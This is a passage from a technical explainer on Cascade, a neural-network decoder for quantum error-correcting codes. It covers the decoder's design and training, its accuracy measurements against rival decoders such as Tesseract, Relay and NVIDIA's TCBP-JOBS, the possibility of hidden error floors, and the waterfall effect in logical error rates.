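The number of blocks, L, has to grow with the code distance, d. On a surface code, each block moves information one site in every direction, so information takes about d blocks to cross a distance-d patch. The team sets L close to d because an error that flips the logical qubit runs from one edge of the patch to the opposite edge. Jin and colleagues use slightly fewer blocks in Rapids, the successor to Cascade that runs on a dedicated chip, with 9 at distance 11 and 17 at distance 19. On the Gross code, information can travel three places around the torus in one step, and the largest Cascade network for that code has 14 blocks.

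### Inside a block

Convolution takes the most computation. Multiplying a list of H numbers by a full H × H matrix takes H² multiplications, and a surface-code layer has 27 of these matrices, so at H = 256 the layer needs about 1.77 million multiplications per site.

Each block therefore shortens the lists to H/4 numbers, does the convolution on the short lists, and expands the result back to H numbers. This design is called a bottleneck. With short lists of 64 numbers, the convolution takes about 111,000 multiplications per site, 16 times fewer than a full-width convolution. Shortening and expanding the lists adds another 33,000, so the whole block takes about 12 times fewer.

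The block then adds its result to its input list, so it only has to learn a correction. A scaling factor of 1/√(2L) keeps the sums from growing too large in deep networks. Before each of the three steps, the network shifts and rescales the numbers to a mean of zero and a variance of one, a standard way to stabilise training.

### Convolution on a torus

Two checks are neighbours if they share a data qubit, and a check in the Gross code has far more neighbours than one in a surface code. Each check touches six data qubits, and each of those belongs to two other checks of the same type, which makes 12 neighbours of the same type. Each qubit also belongs to three checks of the opposite type, but these 18 connections lead to only nine different checks because overlapping checks of opposite types always share two qubits. Including the check itself, there are 22 positions. The convolution covers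 three consecutive rounds, so a layer would need 66 matrices.

Cascade reduces the number of matrices in each layer from 66 to 24 by sending every message through the shared qubit, as belief propagation does. Each layer first passes lists from checks to data qubits and then from data qubits back to checks. In each step, a node has six neighbours in each of two rounds, so 12 matrices are enough. The layer still reaches all the same checks.

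Standard machine-learning software has no built-in convolution for a torus with such long steps, so the team wrote its own code for graphics processors. The surface-code convolution uses only 27 matrices, so the team did not split it, as this would have saved little.

### From lists to probabilities

After the last block, one more convolution transfers the lists from the checks to the data qubits. For each logical qubit, the network averages the lists of the data qubits in the logical operator, the set of qubits whose joint parity gives the logical value. On a surface code, this set can be a line of d qubits across the patch. A small two-layer network turns the average into a single number z, and the probability of a logical flip is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 50% when z is 0 and 99% when z is 4.6. In the example of the single flipped qubit, the network should predict a logical flip if and only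 if the qubit lies on the line.

Averaging keeps the network small. The convolutional network tested on surface codes in *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (Yan, Li and Du, 2026) instead feeds the results from all sites into one large final layer. It grew from 8.8 million weights at distance 7 to 32.5 million at distance 9. A distance-13 copy of Cascade that *CoDecoder* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) built from the published description has 2.5 million weights.

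For the Gross code, Cascade gives twelve separate flip probabilities, one for each logical qubit. This is simpler than the method of Blue and colleagues, whose network predicts the flips one after another, but it ignores any correlation between the flips. Suppose two logical qubits have a 40% chance of no flip, a 30% chance that only the first flips, and a 30% chance that both flip. The first qubit then has a 60% chance of flipping and the second a 30% chance. Deciding each qubit separately gives "only the first flips", which is right 30% of the time, while "no flip" would be right 40% of the time.

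Guang and colleagues tested how independent outputs affect the failure rate on the 72-qubit bicycle code at p = 0.3%. They trained small networks, with three blocks of width 128, on the same 200 million shots. Networks with twelve independent outputs failed 3.8 to 5 times as often as networks that scored all 4,096 combinations of those outputs jointly. A larger network seems to make up for much of this difference, since the team's full-size copy of Cascade, which has independent outputs, failed less often than their best small network with joint scoring.

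The readout also requires the complete experiment, but a working quantum computer produces rounds without a fixed end. In Rapids, Jin and colleagues replaced the readout with a small recurrent network that updates a running prediction after every round.

### Convolution compared with attention

AlphaQubit 2 uses attention, in which each site uses the current lists to compute how much weight to give every other site. Attention is more flexible than convolution, where the weights depend only on the step between two sites. To test whether this flexibility helps, Gu and colleagues trained three networks for a distance-15 surface code, each with 8 layers and a width of 256. One used convolution, one used attention among nearby sites, and one used attention across the whole code.

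The team compared the networks at equal amounts of training computation, because a training step takes more computation in some designs than in others. At a physical error rate of 8%, convolution reached the lowest logical error rate, matching Tesseract. Local attention levelled off at a higher logical error rate. Full attention did worst and needed more computation to reach any given accuracy. The team concludes that locality brings the largest gain and that shared, directional rules account for the rest.

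The comparison covers only one network size and errors only on data qubits. The team also tuned all three networks itself, and specialists in attention might have got better results from the other two. The team's local attention treated all neighbours alike, which attention doesn't have to do. *Efficient foundation decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that uses the relative position of two sites and beat correlated matching on a distance-19 surface code under circuit-level noise. AlphaQubit 2, which also uses attention, comes close to the accuracy of the best slow decoders.

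Evidence from smaller codes suggests that convolution mainly makes training faster. Yan, Li and Du trained a convolutional network and a transformer on a distance-9 surface code under circuit-level noise. Both ended with failure rates of 0.47% to 0.49% per shot. The convolutional network needed about 45 minutes of training to perform as well as a matching decoder, and the transformer needed about 500.

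### Training on simulated errors

The training data come from Stim, a widely used simulator of error-correction circuits. Each example pairs a syndrome with a label recording whether each logical qubit flipped. Stim generates new examples throughout training, so the network never trains on the same one twice and cannot memorise them. Gu and colleagues trained the network for 80,000 steps of 3,328 examples each, or about 270 million examples in total.

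The network learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the labels. If q is the predicted probability of a flip and y is the label (1 for a flip, 0 for none), the loss is

$$-\,y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

A network that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A prediction of 99% has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. The effect of an example on the weights is proportional to q − y, so a confident, correct prediction barely changes them.

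Training the decoder at the low noise levels for which it is meant is impractical. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues explain on their project page, *Cascade*, that logical failures are so rare at these levels that the network would need an enormous number of examples to learn from them. At p = 0.1%, Cascade fails on the Gross code about once in 10¹⁰ rounds per logical qubit. With twelve logical qubits and twelve rounds per shot, that is about 1.4 failures per 100 million shots, so a training run of 300 million examples would contain about four shots that the finished decoder gets wrong.

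The team trains each network at a single high noise level, 0.7% for surface codes and 0.55% for bicycle codes, where difficult cases are common. It then uses the same network at much lower noise levels.

This carries a risk, because the right answer can depend on the noise level. In the first section's example, the 200 four-fault errors together were about twice as likely as the single three-fault error at p = 1%. At p = 0.1%, each additional fault makes an error about 1,000 times less likely, so the three-fault error is about five times as likely as the 200 four-fault errors combined. The network isn't given p directly, although the number of triggered checks partly indicates it.

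The transfer worked well when Yan, Li and Du trained a small network at p = 0.5% and tested it at error rates down to 0.1% on surface codes of distance 5 and 7. The network beat matching wherever failures were frequent enough to tell the two decoders apart. Additional training at each lower error rate changed the failure rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

### Why training starts at low noise

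A network trained from random weights directly at a high target noise level can go for a long time without doing better than a coin flip. *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds* (2026) calls this stall "conditional collapse", in which the network gives the average answer regardless of the syndrome.

The stall makes sense if one considers what the label measures. It depends on whether an odd or even number of errors crossed the logical operator, so one misread error reverses the answer. Suppose that a shot contains n separate clusters of errors and the network reads each one correctly with probability a. Its final answer is then right with probability

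$$\frac{1+(2a-1)^n}{2}$$

With a = 0.9, this is 82% for two clusters and 50.0007% for 50. At high noise, a network that has learned to read nine out of ten clusters correctly is therefore barely more accurate than chance, so training has almost no signal to learn from. At low noise, a typical shot contains only a few clusters, so the same skill immediately improves accuracy.

Gu and colleagues solve the problem by training the network in three stages. They train it briefly at low noise until it does better than chance, then raise the noise linearly to the target level, and hold it there until training ends. The first two stages take at most 2% of the steps, or about 1,600 out of 80,000. Jin and colleagues train Rapids in much the same way and begin to raise the noise once the training error falls to 2%.

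Starting from the weights of a network for a smaller code can also prevent the stall. Yan, Li and colleagues did this with a transformer for the distance-19 surface code, and its accuracy rose almost immediately. When they started from random weights, accuracy was still 50% after 2,000 steps. They used 290 million examples at distance 19, close to Cascade's total.

AlphaQubit 2's training was more elaborate than Cascade's. Senior and colleagues mixed noise levels throughout training, because the network learned more easily when some examples had low noise. In 80% of the examples, they blanked out half of the check representations in every round. They also had the network predict the logical outcome at every round as well as at the end. Cascade uses neither the blanking nor the extra predictions, and it trained on roughly a tenth of the two to three billion examples used for AlphaQubit 2.

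The largest Cascade network, for the distance-19 surface code, took about 200 hours to train on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. The largest network for bicycle codes took less than 100 hours. These figures are for one training run, and every code needs its own network.

Cascade's code and trained networks are not public, but the published recipe appears to be enough to reproduce it. Guang and colleagues rebuilt the network for the 72-qubit bicycle code with 14 blocks of width 512 and 19.7 million weights in total. The published error rates were 2% to 5% above theirs at physical error rates of 0.1% to 0.3%, and 19% below at 0.4%. The Cascade preprint doesn't completely specify its noise model, so Guang and colleagues chose one that reproduced the published results for the other decoders, which means the match is not a fully independent check.

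### How wide the network has to be

A network can do well at the noise level used in training and still fail at lower ones. Gu and colleagues tested this by training eight-layer networks of different widths for a distance-15 surface code at 13% noise, again with errors only on data qubits. They then measured the logical error rate $P_L$ at lower noise levels and fitted it to a power law, $P_L \propto p^m$, where p is the physical error rate. A larger exponent m means that logical errors fall faster as the hardware improves. Halving the physical error rate divides the logical error rate by 256 when m = 8, but by only 64 when m = 6.

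Networks narrower than about 64 had smaller exponents than ordinary matching, so they performed worse than it at low noise, though they did reasonably well near 13%. At widths of about 64 and above, the exponent m levelled off near 8, the value in the standard formula for distance 15. Widening the network further still reduced errors at every noise level.

The project page says that small networks "memorize the training distribution". Every training example was new, so they can't have memorised individual examples. More likely, a narrow network has the capacity to learn only the patterns that matter most at high noise. Misreading a few rare errors with a small number of faults makes little difference at 13% noise. At low noise, errors with few faults cause almost all the remaining failures, so the same mistakes dominate the result.

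This experiment takes little compute because it uses data-only noise, but it doesn't show how much width matters under the more realistic circuit-level noise. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence in Rapids, where they trained networks of width 32, 64 and 128 for the Gross code under circuit-level noise. At p = 0.1%, the widest made about 100 times fewer errors than the narrowest.

Width also seems to be a better use of computation than dense connections. On a distance-9 colour code, Jin and colleagues compared two networks that needed about the same number of operations per round. One had a width of 128 and few connections between the numbers in each list. The other had a width of 64 and three times as many weights as the sparsest design of that width. The wide, sparse network made 1.5 times fewer errors, probably because its longer lists can hold more information at each site.

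### Data or architecture?

Yan, Li and Du reached a seemingly opposite conclusion when they compared five types of network on surface codes of distance 3 to 9. They found that the amount of training data mattered more than the complexity of the network. A simple network trained on ten million examples consistently beat more complex ones trained on sets of the usual size.

The networks memorised their training examples when they had too few of them. At distance 7, a convolutional network trained on 100,000 examples reached almost zero training loss, but its loss on new examples was 0.56 higher. With five million examples, the gap shrank to about 0.01.

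Yan, Li and Du found that more data helped only up to a point. They also trained a network on an unlimited stream of new examples, as Gu and colleagues do. At distance 7, this network used 36 times as many examples as before, but its failure rate fell only from 0.61% to 0.56% per shot. Accuracy in these tests levelled off at ten million examples. Cascade trains on about 30 times as many, although it also has to handle much larger codes.

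Training data could not make up for a network structure that did not suit the code. The convolutional networks and the transformer beat matching at every distance. A network with no built-in geometry, in which every input connects to every unit, did about as well at distances 3 and 5 but much worse on larger codes. At distance 9, it failed on 16.9% of shots after training on five million examples, compared with 0.64% for matching. A network modelled on belief propagation, with learned messages that did not take direction into account, failed on 2.9% of shots at distance 5, compared with 1.6% for BP+OSD. Yan, Li and Du attribute this to the short loops in the surface code's graph, which also cause problems for ordinary belief propagation.

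These results fit the case for Cascade's geometric design, and they conflict with the width experiment less than they first appear to. Yan, Li and Du found that about 100,000 weights were enough for near-best accuracy on small surface codes, but they compared the network types at p = 0.5%, the noise level used in training. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, narrow networks looked adequate near the training level and showed their weakness only at lower noise. Yan, Li and Du did test one network at lower noise, but it had 64 channels at distance 5 and 128 at distance 7, which is at least the width at which Gu and colleagues saw the exponent level off.

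## How its accuracy was measured, and how rivals compare

Every accuracy figure for Cascade comes from counting failures in simulated memory experiments. The size of Cascade's lead over rival decoders depends on how those decoders were set up. Two decoders published later in 2026 reached similar accuracy without a large neural network.

### From failed shots to an error rate

A simulation gives the fraction of shots that fail. A shot fails if the decoder gets any of the code's logical qubits wrong, so this fraction is a block failure rate. This rate grows with the number of logical qubits, k, and the number of rounds, R. To compare codes of different sizes, Gu and colleagues convert it into a rate per logical qubit per round, $P_L$.

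The conversion assumes that each logical qubit flips independently with probability $P_L$ in every round. Two flips cancel, so a qubit ends up right if it flipped an even number of times. The chance of this, s, is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2P_L)^R$$

The shot succeeds only if all k qubits end up right, so the block failure rate, $P_{\text{block}}$, is $1-s^k$. The preprint's formula reverses this calculation to obtain $P_L$. It is easiest to read in two steps:

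$$s = (1-P_{\text{block}})^{1/k}, \qquad P_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(2s-1)^{1/R}\right]$$

When failures are rare, the full formula gives almost the same result as dividing the block failure rate by kR. For example, Guang and colleagues ran their rebuilt copy of Cascade on the 72-qubit bicycle code at p = 0.2%, and it failed on 8,074 of 11 million shots, a block failure rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by 12 logical qubits and 6 rounds gives a $P_L$ of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The full formula matters only at high noise. If half of all Gross-code shots fail, simple division gives 0.35% and the formula gives 0.49%.

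One set of faults can flip several logical qubits of a bicycle code at once. Such an event is counted in the formula as roughly one flip, so a particular logical qubit may flip more often than $P_L$. This does not affect the block rate, which at $P_L$ = 10⁻¹⁰ is about one failure in 800 million rounds for a Gross-code block.

A memory experiment also detects only one kind of logical flip, either bit or phase. A general quantum state is exposed to both, which roughly doubles its error rate. Neither point affects comparisons between decoders on the same code.

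### The cost of seeing rare failures

The precision of a measured error rate depends on the number of failures. With 100 failures, the statistical uncertainty is about 10%.

The lowest logical error rate in the preprint is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, a Gross-code shot with 12 logical qubits and 12 rounds fails with probability 144 × 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Collecting 100 failures would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ shots.

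Tesseract can take up to a second per shot. At that speed, one processor core would need about 1,100 years to decode 3.5 × 10¹⁰ Gross-code shots. Guang and colleagues' copy of Cascade took 7 to 12 microseconds per round on the 72-qubit code when it decoded shots in large batches. At 10 microseconds per round, one graphics processor would decode the same number of Gross-code shots in about seven weeks. Only fast decoders can therefore be tested directly at such low error rates. Gu and colleagues plot 95% credible intervals but don't give the number of failures for each point.

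### Results on bicycle codes

The preprint's main result is for the Gross code at p = 0.1%, using the largest bicycle-code network (14 blocks of width 512). The rates below for Relay and BP+OSD follow from the ratios Gu and colleagues report.

| Decoder | Settings | Logical error rate | Compared with Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 14 blocks, width 512 | About 10⁻¹⁰ | – |
| Tesseract | Short-beam preset | About 10⁻¹⁰ | Comparable |
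| Relay | Tuned as its developers recommend | About 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 17 times higher |
| BP+OSD | Software defaults, 30 iterations | About 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 times higher |

These ratios apply only at a physical error rate of p = 0.1%. Cascade's lead over BP+OSD is smaller at higher p because its logical error rate falls faster than BP+OSD's as p decreases.

On the larger bicycle code, with 288 data qubits and distance 18, Cascade reaches a logical error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ at twice the physical error rate, p = 0.2%. This result has less support because Tesseract was too slow to run on that code at all, and BP+OSD was too slow at the lower noise levels. Relay was the only rival left at those levels, so the tests don't show how close Cascade comes to the best possible accuracy on the code.

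### Results on surface codes

For surface codes, Gu and colleagues fixed p at 0.2%, varied the distance from 7 to 19, and fitted Λ, the factor by which the logical error rate falls each time the distance increases by two. Over the six steps from 7 to 19, the rate falls by a factor of Λ⁶.

| Decoder | Λ | Reduction from distance 7 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 5.0 | 16,000 times |
| Correlated matching | 7.8 | 230,000 times |
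| Cascade | 8.4 | 350,000 times |
| Tesseract | 9.1 | 570,000 times |

Over this range, Cascade improves on ordinary matching by a factor of about 22 but on correlated matching by only 1.6, and it is worse than Tesseract by a factor of 1.6. It reaches a logical error rate of about 10⁻⁹ at distance 15, whereas ordinary matching needs distance 19. Its advantage over correlated matching, the better of the two conventional decoders, is much smaller than its advantage on the Gross code.

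Guang and colleagues found a similar gap with their own copy of Cascade on a distance-13 surface code. Correlated matching failed 26% more often than the copy at p = 0.6% and 30% more often at p = 0.35%. Their noise model differs from the preprint's, for example by making the final round noiseless, so the exact percentages don't apply to the preprint's setup.

### How much the rivals' settings matter

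The factor of 4,000 over BP+OSD is the least reliable of the ratios. Gu and colleagues ran BP+OSD with the default settings of a standard software package, and the preprint implies an error rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per logical qubit per round for the Gross code. The Bravyi figure, also from BP+OSD, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, some 24 times lower. Differences in the noise model may explain part of the gap. Compared with the Bravyi figure, Cascade's error rate is lower by a factor of about 170.

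Relay's accuracy depends on whether it decodes the two types of check separately or together. On the 72-qubit code at p = 0.3%, Guang and colleagues found that it failed on 1.38% of shots using one type alone and 0.55% using both, but using both took 26 times as long. On the Gross code at the same noise level, Müller and colleagues found that joint decoding reduced failures by about a factor of ten. Gu and colleagues say they tuned Relay by its developers' procedure, but they don't say which version they ran. If they ran the separate version, the slower joint version could close much of the 17-fold gap.

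Tesseract ran in its short-beam preset, which keeps fewer candidates during the search and is faster but less accurate than the long-beam preset. In *TCBP-JOBS*, Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested both presets against a new decoder from NVIDIA. On the Gross code at p = 0.2%, the short-beam preset failed on 50 of about 355,000 shots. On the same set of shots, the long-beam preset failed about 22 times and NVIDIA's decoder 11 times.

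The short-beam preset is therefore not a reliable stand-in for the best possible decoder at p = 0.2%. In one of the preprint's captions, Cascade has lower error rates than Tesseract on the bicycle codes, which may partly reflect the choice of preset. On surface codes, the preset failed 1.1 times as often as NVIDIA's decoder at distance 7 and 3 times as often at distance 13, so the best achievable Λ may be higher than 9.1.

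The choice of preset seems to matter less at p = 0.1%, where Gu and colleagues make their main claim for the Gross code. Short-beam Tesseract failed 53 times in 222 million shots, and NVIDIA's decoder failed 55 times.

### Rebuilding Cascade

Guang and colleagues ran the only independent test of the network itself, using a copy of Cascade they built from the preprint. They needed the copy to test their own small network, which handles easy shots and passes hard ones to a stronger decoder.

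To match the preprint's noise, extra noise was added after resets and before measurements, and the final measurement was made noisy. With these changes, BP+OSD, Relay and Tesseract failed about as often as the preprint reports. The match for Tesseract is based on only 17 to 20 failures.

The copy's error rates differ from the published ones by more than chance could explain, except at p = 0.1%. The largest difference, 19% at p = 0.4%, is still tiny compared with the factors of 17 and 4,000 at issue.

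The test also showed that the copy was not optimal. When Guang and colleagues combined the copy's output with that of their small network on the hardest shots, the pair failed 18% less often than the copy alone at p = 0.2% and 14% less often at 0.3%. An optimal decoder, which always picks the most likely class of errors, could not be improved this way.

The team rebuilt Cascade for the 72-qubit code and the distance-13 surface code but not for the Gross code, so support for the 10⁻¹⁰ figure has to come from other decoders.

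### Similar accuracy from belief propagation

*High-rate qLDPC processors* (Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides that support. The team, from Caltech and the company Oratomic, developed a decoder to test a new family of quantum LDPC codes and also ran it on the Gross code. They call it a telescoping decoder because it tries increasingly thorough methods on each shot and stops at the first one that gives an acceptable answer.

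- **Stage 1** runs a short round of belief propagation on a graphics processor, using only one type of check.
- **Stage 2** runs Relay-BP on both types of check. It first rewrites the graph to remove the short loops that Y errors create. It accepts an answer only if the first few attempts to find a solution all agree on which logical qubits flipped.
- **Stage 3** runs slower forms of belief propagation on an ordinary processor. They update one check at a time and retry with slightly altered fault probabilities.
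- **Stage 4** finds the single most likely error with an exact solver.

On the Gross code at p = 0.1%, more than 99% of shots finished in stage 1. Of 2.4 billion shots, about 310 reached stage 3 and two reached stage 4. The solver later decoded those two correctly, but Bhardwaj and colleagues counted them as failures, so the reported accuracy comes entirely from belief propagation.

The decoder failed 23 times in the 2.4 billion shots, which gives a logical error rate of 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per logical qubit per round. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. At p = 0.2%, it failed 54 times in 28 million shots, a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

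This result can be compared directly with Cascade's. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they used the same fault lists as Gu and colleagues, those published with Relay-BP, which give the probability of every possible fault and the checks it triggers. Bhardwaj and colleagues took the error rates for Cascade and the other decoders from the preprint's graphs. They conclude that their decoder is more accurate than Cascade at p = 0.1% and matches Tesseract. Given the confidence interval, it probably leads Cascade by no more than a factor of about two.

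The agreement makes Cascade's figure of 10⁻¹⁰ much more credible, since a completely different kind of decoder had nearly the same error rate under the same noise. But it also weakens the argument that this accuracy requires a neural network. The telescoping decoder uses Relay-BP as one of its main components, yet it made about 25 times fewer errors than the preprint's Relay, so much of the gap between Relay and Cascade came from how Relay-BP was used.

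Bhardwaj and colleagues also put the telescoping decoder's throughput at nearly twice that of the Cascade network closest to it in accuracy. The decoder averaged 5.5 to 6.2 microseconds per round at p = 0.1% on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and one CPU core, while the Cascade network ran on the newer H200. Stage 2 takes about 830 microseconds per round, but only 0.65% of shots need it, so it adds 5.4 microseconds to the average.

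However, its throughput falls at higher physical error rates because more shots need the later stages, whereas Cascade takes the same time for every shot. This difference matters most when a quantum computer has to wait for one particular answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that, for their own codes, a version on dedicated chips would take 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds on average. A rare case that reached the exact solver would take 5 to 8 seconds on average, and up to a minute.

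### NVIDIA's decoder

TCBP-JOBS, the NVIDIA decoder, improves the ranking of faults that BP+OSD relies on. When belief propagation doesn't settle, its final totals may still be oscillating, so the ranking depends partly on when the algorithm happened to stop.

The first half of the method, trajectory-calibrated belief propagation (TCBP), uses the totals from all ten iterations. A tiny neural network with 529 weights takes each fault's history as input and estimates the probability that the fault occurred. The same network is used for every fault, and training takes about ten seconds. Howe and colleagues tested the new ranking of faults on the Gross code at p = 0.3% with the simplest form of OSD, and the share of failed shots fell from 30.8% to 8.2%.

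The second half, jittered OSD beam search (JOBS), uses 16 rankings of the faults, 15 of them with random changes that mostly swap faults of similar probability. OSD finds a solution for each ranking. From each solution, the decoder searches for likelier ones by adding or removing a fault and adjusting others so that the set still matches the syndrome. It keeps the 32 best sets at each step and returns the most likely one from all 16 searches.

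On one GB200 graphics processor, the decoder took 4.1 milliseconds to decode a 12-round Gross-code shot at p = 0.2%. It also decoded a Tesseract benchmark of 24.2 million shots in 45 minutes, while Tesseract had taken 130,257 processor-thread hours.

Howe and colleagues also simulated a logical operation, a joint measurement of two logical qubits in a Gross-code block. At p = 0.2%, their decoder failed on 27 of 100,000 shots. Tesseract failed on 41 at its most accurate tested setting, and Relay-BP failed on 2,753. The Cascade preprint reports only memory experiments, so Cascade's accuracy during operations on the Gross code is unknown.

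The published error rates of Cascade and NVIDIA's TCBP-JOBS are not comparable, because the noise models differ. Howe and colleagues tested TCBP-JOBS with SI1000, a model based on superconducting chips in which measurements fail more often than gates. They recorded 55 failures in 222 million shots at p = 0.1%, which corresponds to a logical error rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. That rate equals Relay's in the preprint and is 17 times Cascade's, but given the different noise models, these figures do not show that TCBP-JOBS is no better than Relay or that it is worse than Cascade.

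Tesseract's short-beam preset had an error rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ in NVIDIA's test but about 10⁻¹⁰ in the Cascade preprint. NVIDIA's harsher noise model accounts for the difference, so error rates from the two tests can't be compared directly. Cascade and NVIDIA's decoder each roughly matched this preset at p = 0.1%, so they are probably close in accuracy at that noise level, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

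### Could an error floor lie below the tested range?

The main objection to a neural decoder is that nobody has proved which errors it corrects. Matching provably corrects every sufficiently small error on a surface code. A trained network might systematically fail to correct a few small errors. As the hardware improved, these would cause most of the remaining failures and create an error floor, much as trapping sets do in belief propagation.

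The network that Blue and colleagues trained for the Gross code, which fell behind BP+OSD at low noise, may be an example.

Cascade's training could leave such gaps. A Gross-code shot contains about 10,000 two-qubit gates, and at the training noise of 0.55%, nearly 60 of them typically fail. The training data therefore rarely or never includes a dangerous set of three or four faults on its own. The network's local design should help, because a small cluster of faults looks much the same whether or not others occur far away.

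Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is missing. But they report that the logical error rate falls steeply down to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with no sign of a floor, which they call strong evidence that the network has no such weakness.

A rough calculation shows that the evidence is strong for common errors but weak for rare ones. In the standard noise model, a particular two-qubit error has a probability of p/15 each time the gate runs, or about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ at p = 0.1%. A particular set of three such errors has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The same pattern can occur at any of 72 places on the torus and in any of 12 rounds. Because Cascade applies the same rules at every place and in every round, it would probably decode the pattern wrongly every time. In 3.5 × 10¹⁰ shots, the pattern would turn up about nine times among some 500 failures, so nobody would notice it.

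In direct sampling, a particular four-fault pattern would turn up an expected 0.0006 times, so the sample would almost certainly miss it. An ideal decoder corrects every four-fault error on the Gross code, because it takes ten faults to change a logical qubit undetected. Direct sampling can therefore show that a decoder doesn't misread a large number of these patterns, but it can't rule out a small number of misread ones.

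NVIDIA's decoder has this kind of hidden weakness. At p = 0.1%, it looked as accurate as Tesseract on the Gross code. Howe and colleagues used rare-event splitting to study much lower physical error rates. The method starts at a noise level where failures are common enough to count, then lowers p in small steps. At each step, it collects sets of faults that make the decoder fail by repeatedly making small changes to a known failing set. It then calculates how much less likely these sets are at the next noise level. Multiplying the failure rate at the starting noise level by the ratios from all the steps gives the logical error rate at the lowest p.

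The team examined 3,840 failing sets at p = 0.02%. Two had only four faults, and 16 had five. Tesseract corrected all 18, and so did NVIDIA's decoder with 64 rankings instead of 16. A single splitting run took about 20 million decoder calls, while direct sampling at p = 0.01% would have needed about 10¹⁴ shots. Cascade is fast enough for the same test, but Gu and colleagues don't report running it.

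Some decoders that don't use neural networks also lack a guarantee. Relay has none, and Tesseract loses its guarantee because it uses shortcuts. On the Gross code, testing is the only way to establish the accuracy of any decoder fast enough to compete with Cascade.

For a Gross-code machine at p = 0.1%, a few misread four-fault patterns would hardly matter, because the measured rate of 10⁻¹⁰ already includes them. They would matter more on better hardware, because a tenfold drop in p makes four-fault failures 10⁴ times rarer but unavoidable failures, which involve at least five faults, at least 10⁵ times rarer. The share of failures due to misread patterns therefore grows at least tenfold. The risk is greatest for the 288-qubit code and the largest surface codes, which are attractive for their low logical error rates but fail too rarely for those rates to be measured directly.

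## The waterfall effect: why errors fall faster than code distance predicts

The standard formula takes its exponent from the fatal errors with the fewest faults. Each fatal error with more faults is less likely, but a code can have so many of them that together they cause most of the failures. When they do, the logical error rate drops faster than the formula predicts as the hardware improves.

### Adding up the failure modes

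A failure mode is a set of faults that makes the decoder wrong, although the decoder would correct any smaller part of the set. Its weight w is the number of faults in it. If each fault has a probability of about p, a particular set of w faults occurs with a probability of about $p^w$. Gu and colleagues write N(w) for the number of failure modes of weight w and add up their probabilities:

$$P_L \approx \sum_w N(w)\,p^w$$

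In the five-bit code, every set of three flips is a failure mode. Sets of four or five flips also make the decoder fail, but they don't count as separate failure modes because they contain failing sets of three. N(3) is therefore 10, all other N(w) are 0, and the sum is 10p³, as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that a code has 10³ failure modes of weight 6 and 10²⁰ of weight 11.

| Physical error rate p | Weight-6 total, 10³p⁶ | Weight-11 total, 10²⁰p¹¹ | Local exponent |
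|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | 10.95 |
| 0.04% | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.5 |
| 0.01% | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻²⁴ | 6.0 |

At p = 0.1%, a given weight-11 mode is 10¹⁵ times less likely than a given weight-6 mode, but there are 10¹⁷ times as many weight-11 modes, so they cause 99% of the failures. Lowering p tenfold to 0.01% makes each weight-11 mode another 10⁵ times rarer relative to a weight-6 mode, and the weight-6 modes then cause almost all failures. The two groups contribute equally when p⁵ = 10³/10²⁰, or p ≈ 0.04%.

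The last column gives the exponent of the power law that best matches the curve at that point. It follows from the sum:

$$m = \frac{\sum_w w\,N(w)\,p^w}{\sum_w N(w)\,p^w}$$

The measured exponent is the average weight of the failure modes that occur, so an exponent of 11 means that a typical failure involves about 11 faults. Lowering the physical error rate p always shifts this average towards lower-weight modes, so in this model the curve can only become shallower as the hardware improves.

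### The fit for the Gross code

Gu and colleagues described Cascade's error rates on the Gross code with two power laws, one with an exponent of 10.8 in the waterfall regime and another with an exponent of 6.4 that takes over at very low noise. BP+OSD's error rates followed a single power law with an exponent of 5.4.

| Curve | Exponent | Reduction in logical errors when p halves |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade, waterfall regime | 10.8 | About 1,800-fold |
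| Cascade, very low noise | 6.4 | 84-fold |
| Standard formula, distance 12 | 6 | 64-fold |
| BP+OSD | 5.4 | 42-fold |

The preprint calls the shallower part a "distance-limited floor" but also reports no error floor. These statements are compatible because the error rate in the shallower part still falls 84-fold each time p is halved, which is far from flat.

Gu and colleagues treat the fitted exponent of 6.4 as roughly the 6 that the formula gives for distance 12. But under circuit-level noise the code's effective distance is only 10, so the exponent must fall to 5 or less at low enough noise. The fitted value is an average over modes of several weights, and the curve bends at least once more at lower noise.

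### Why a weak decoder hides the effect

N(w) depends on the decoder as well as the code, because a poor decoder turns harmless sets of faults into failure modes. Suppose a weaker decoder for the invented code also fails on a million sets of five faults. At p = 0.1%, these sets add 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁹ to the logical error rate, 10,000 times as much as all the weight-11 modes. The curve therefore has an exponent of 5 at that error rate, and the weight-11 modes dominate only above p = 0.46%. BP+OSD seems to have the same problem on the Gross code, where its exponent is 5.4.

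Gu and colleagues say that nobody had studied the effect in quantum codes because existing decoders were not accurate enough. This is true of BP+OSD, but Tesseract was accurate enough. It was too slow to trace the steep curve to its lower end.

### Surface codes and the choice of noise model

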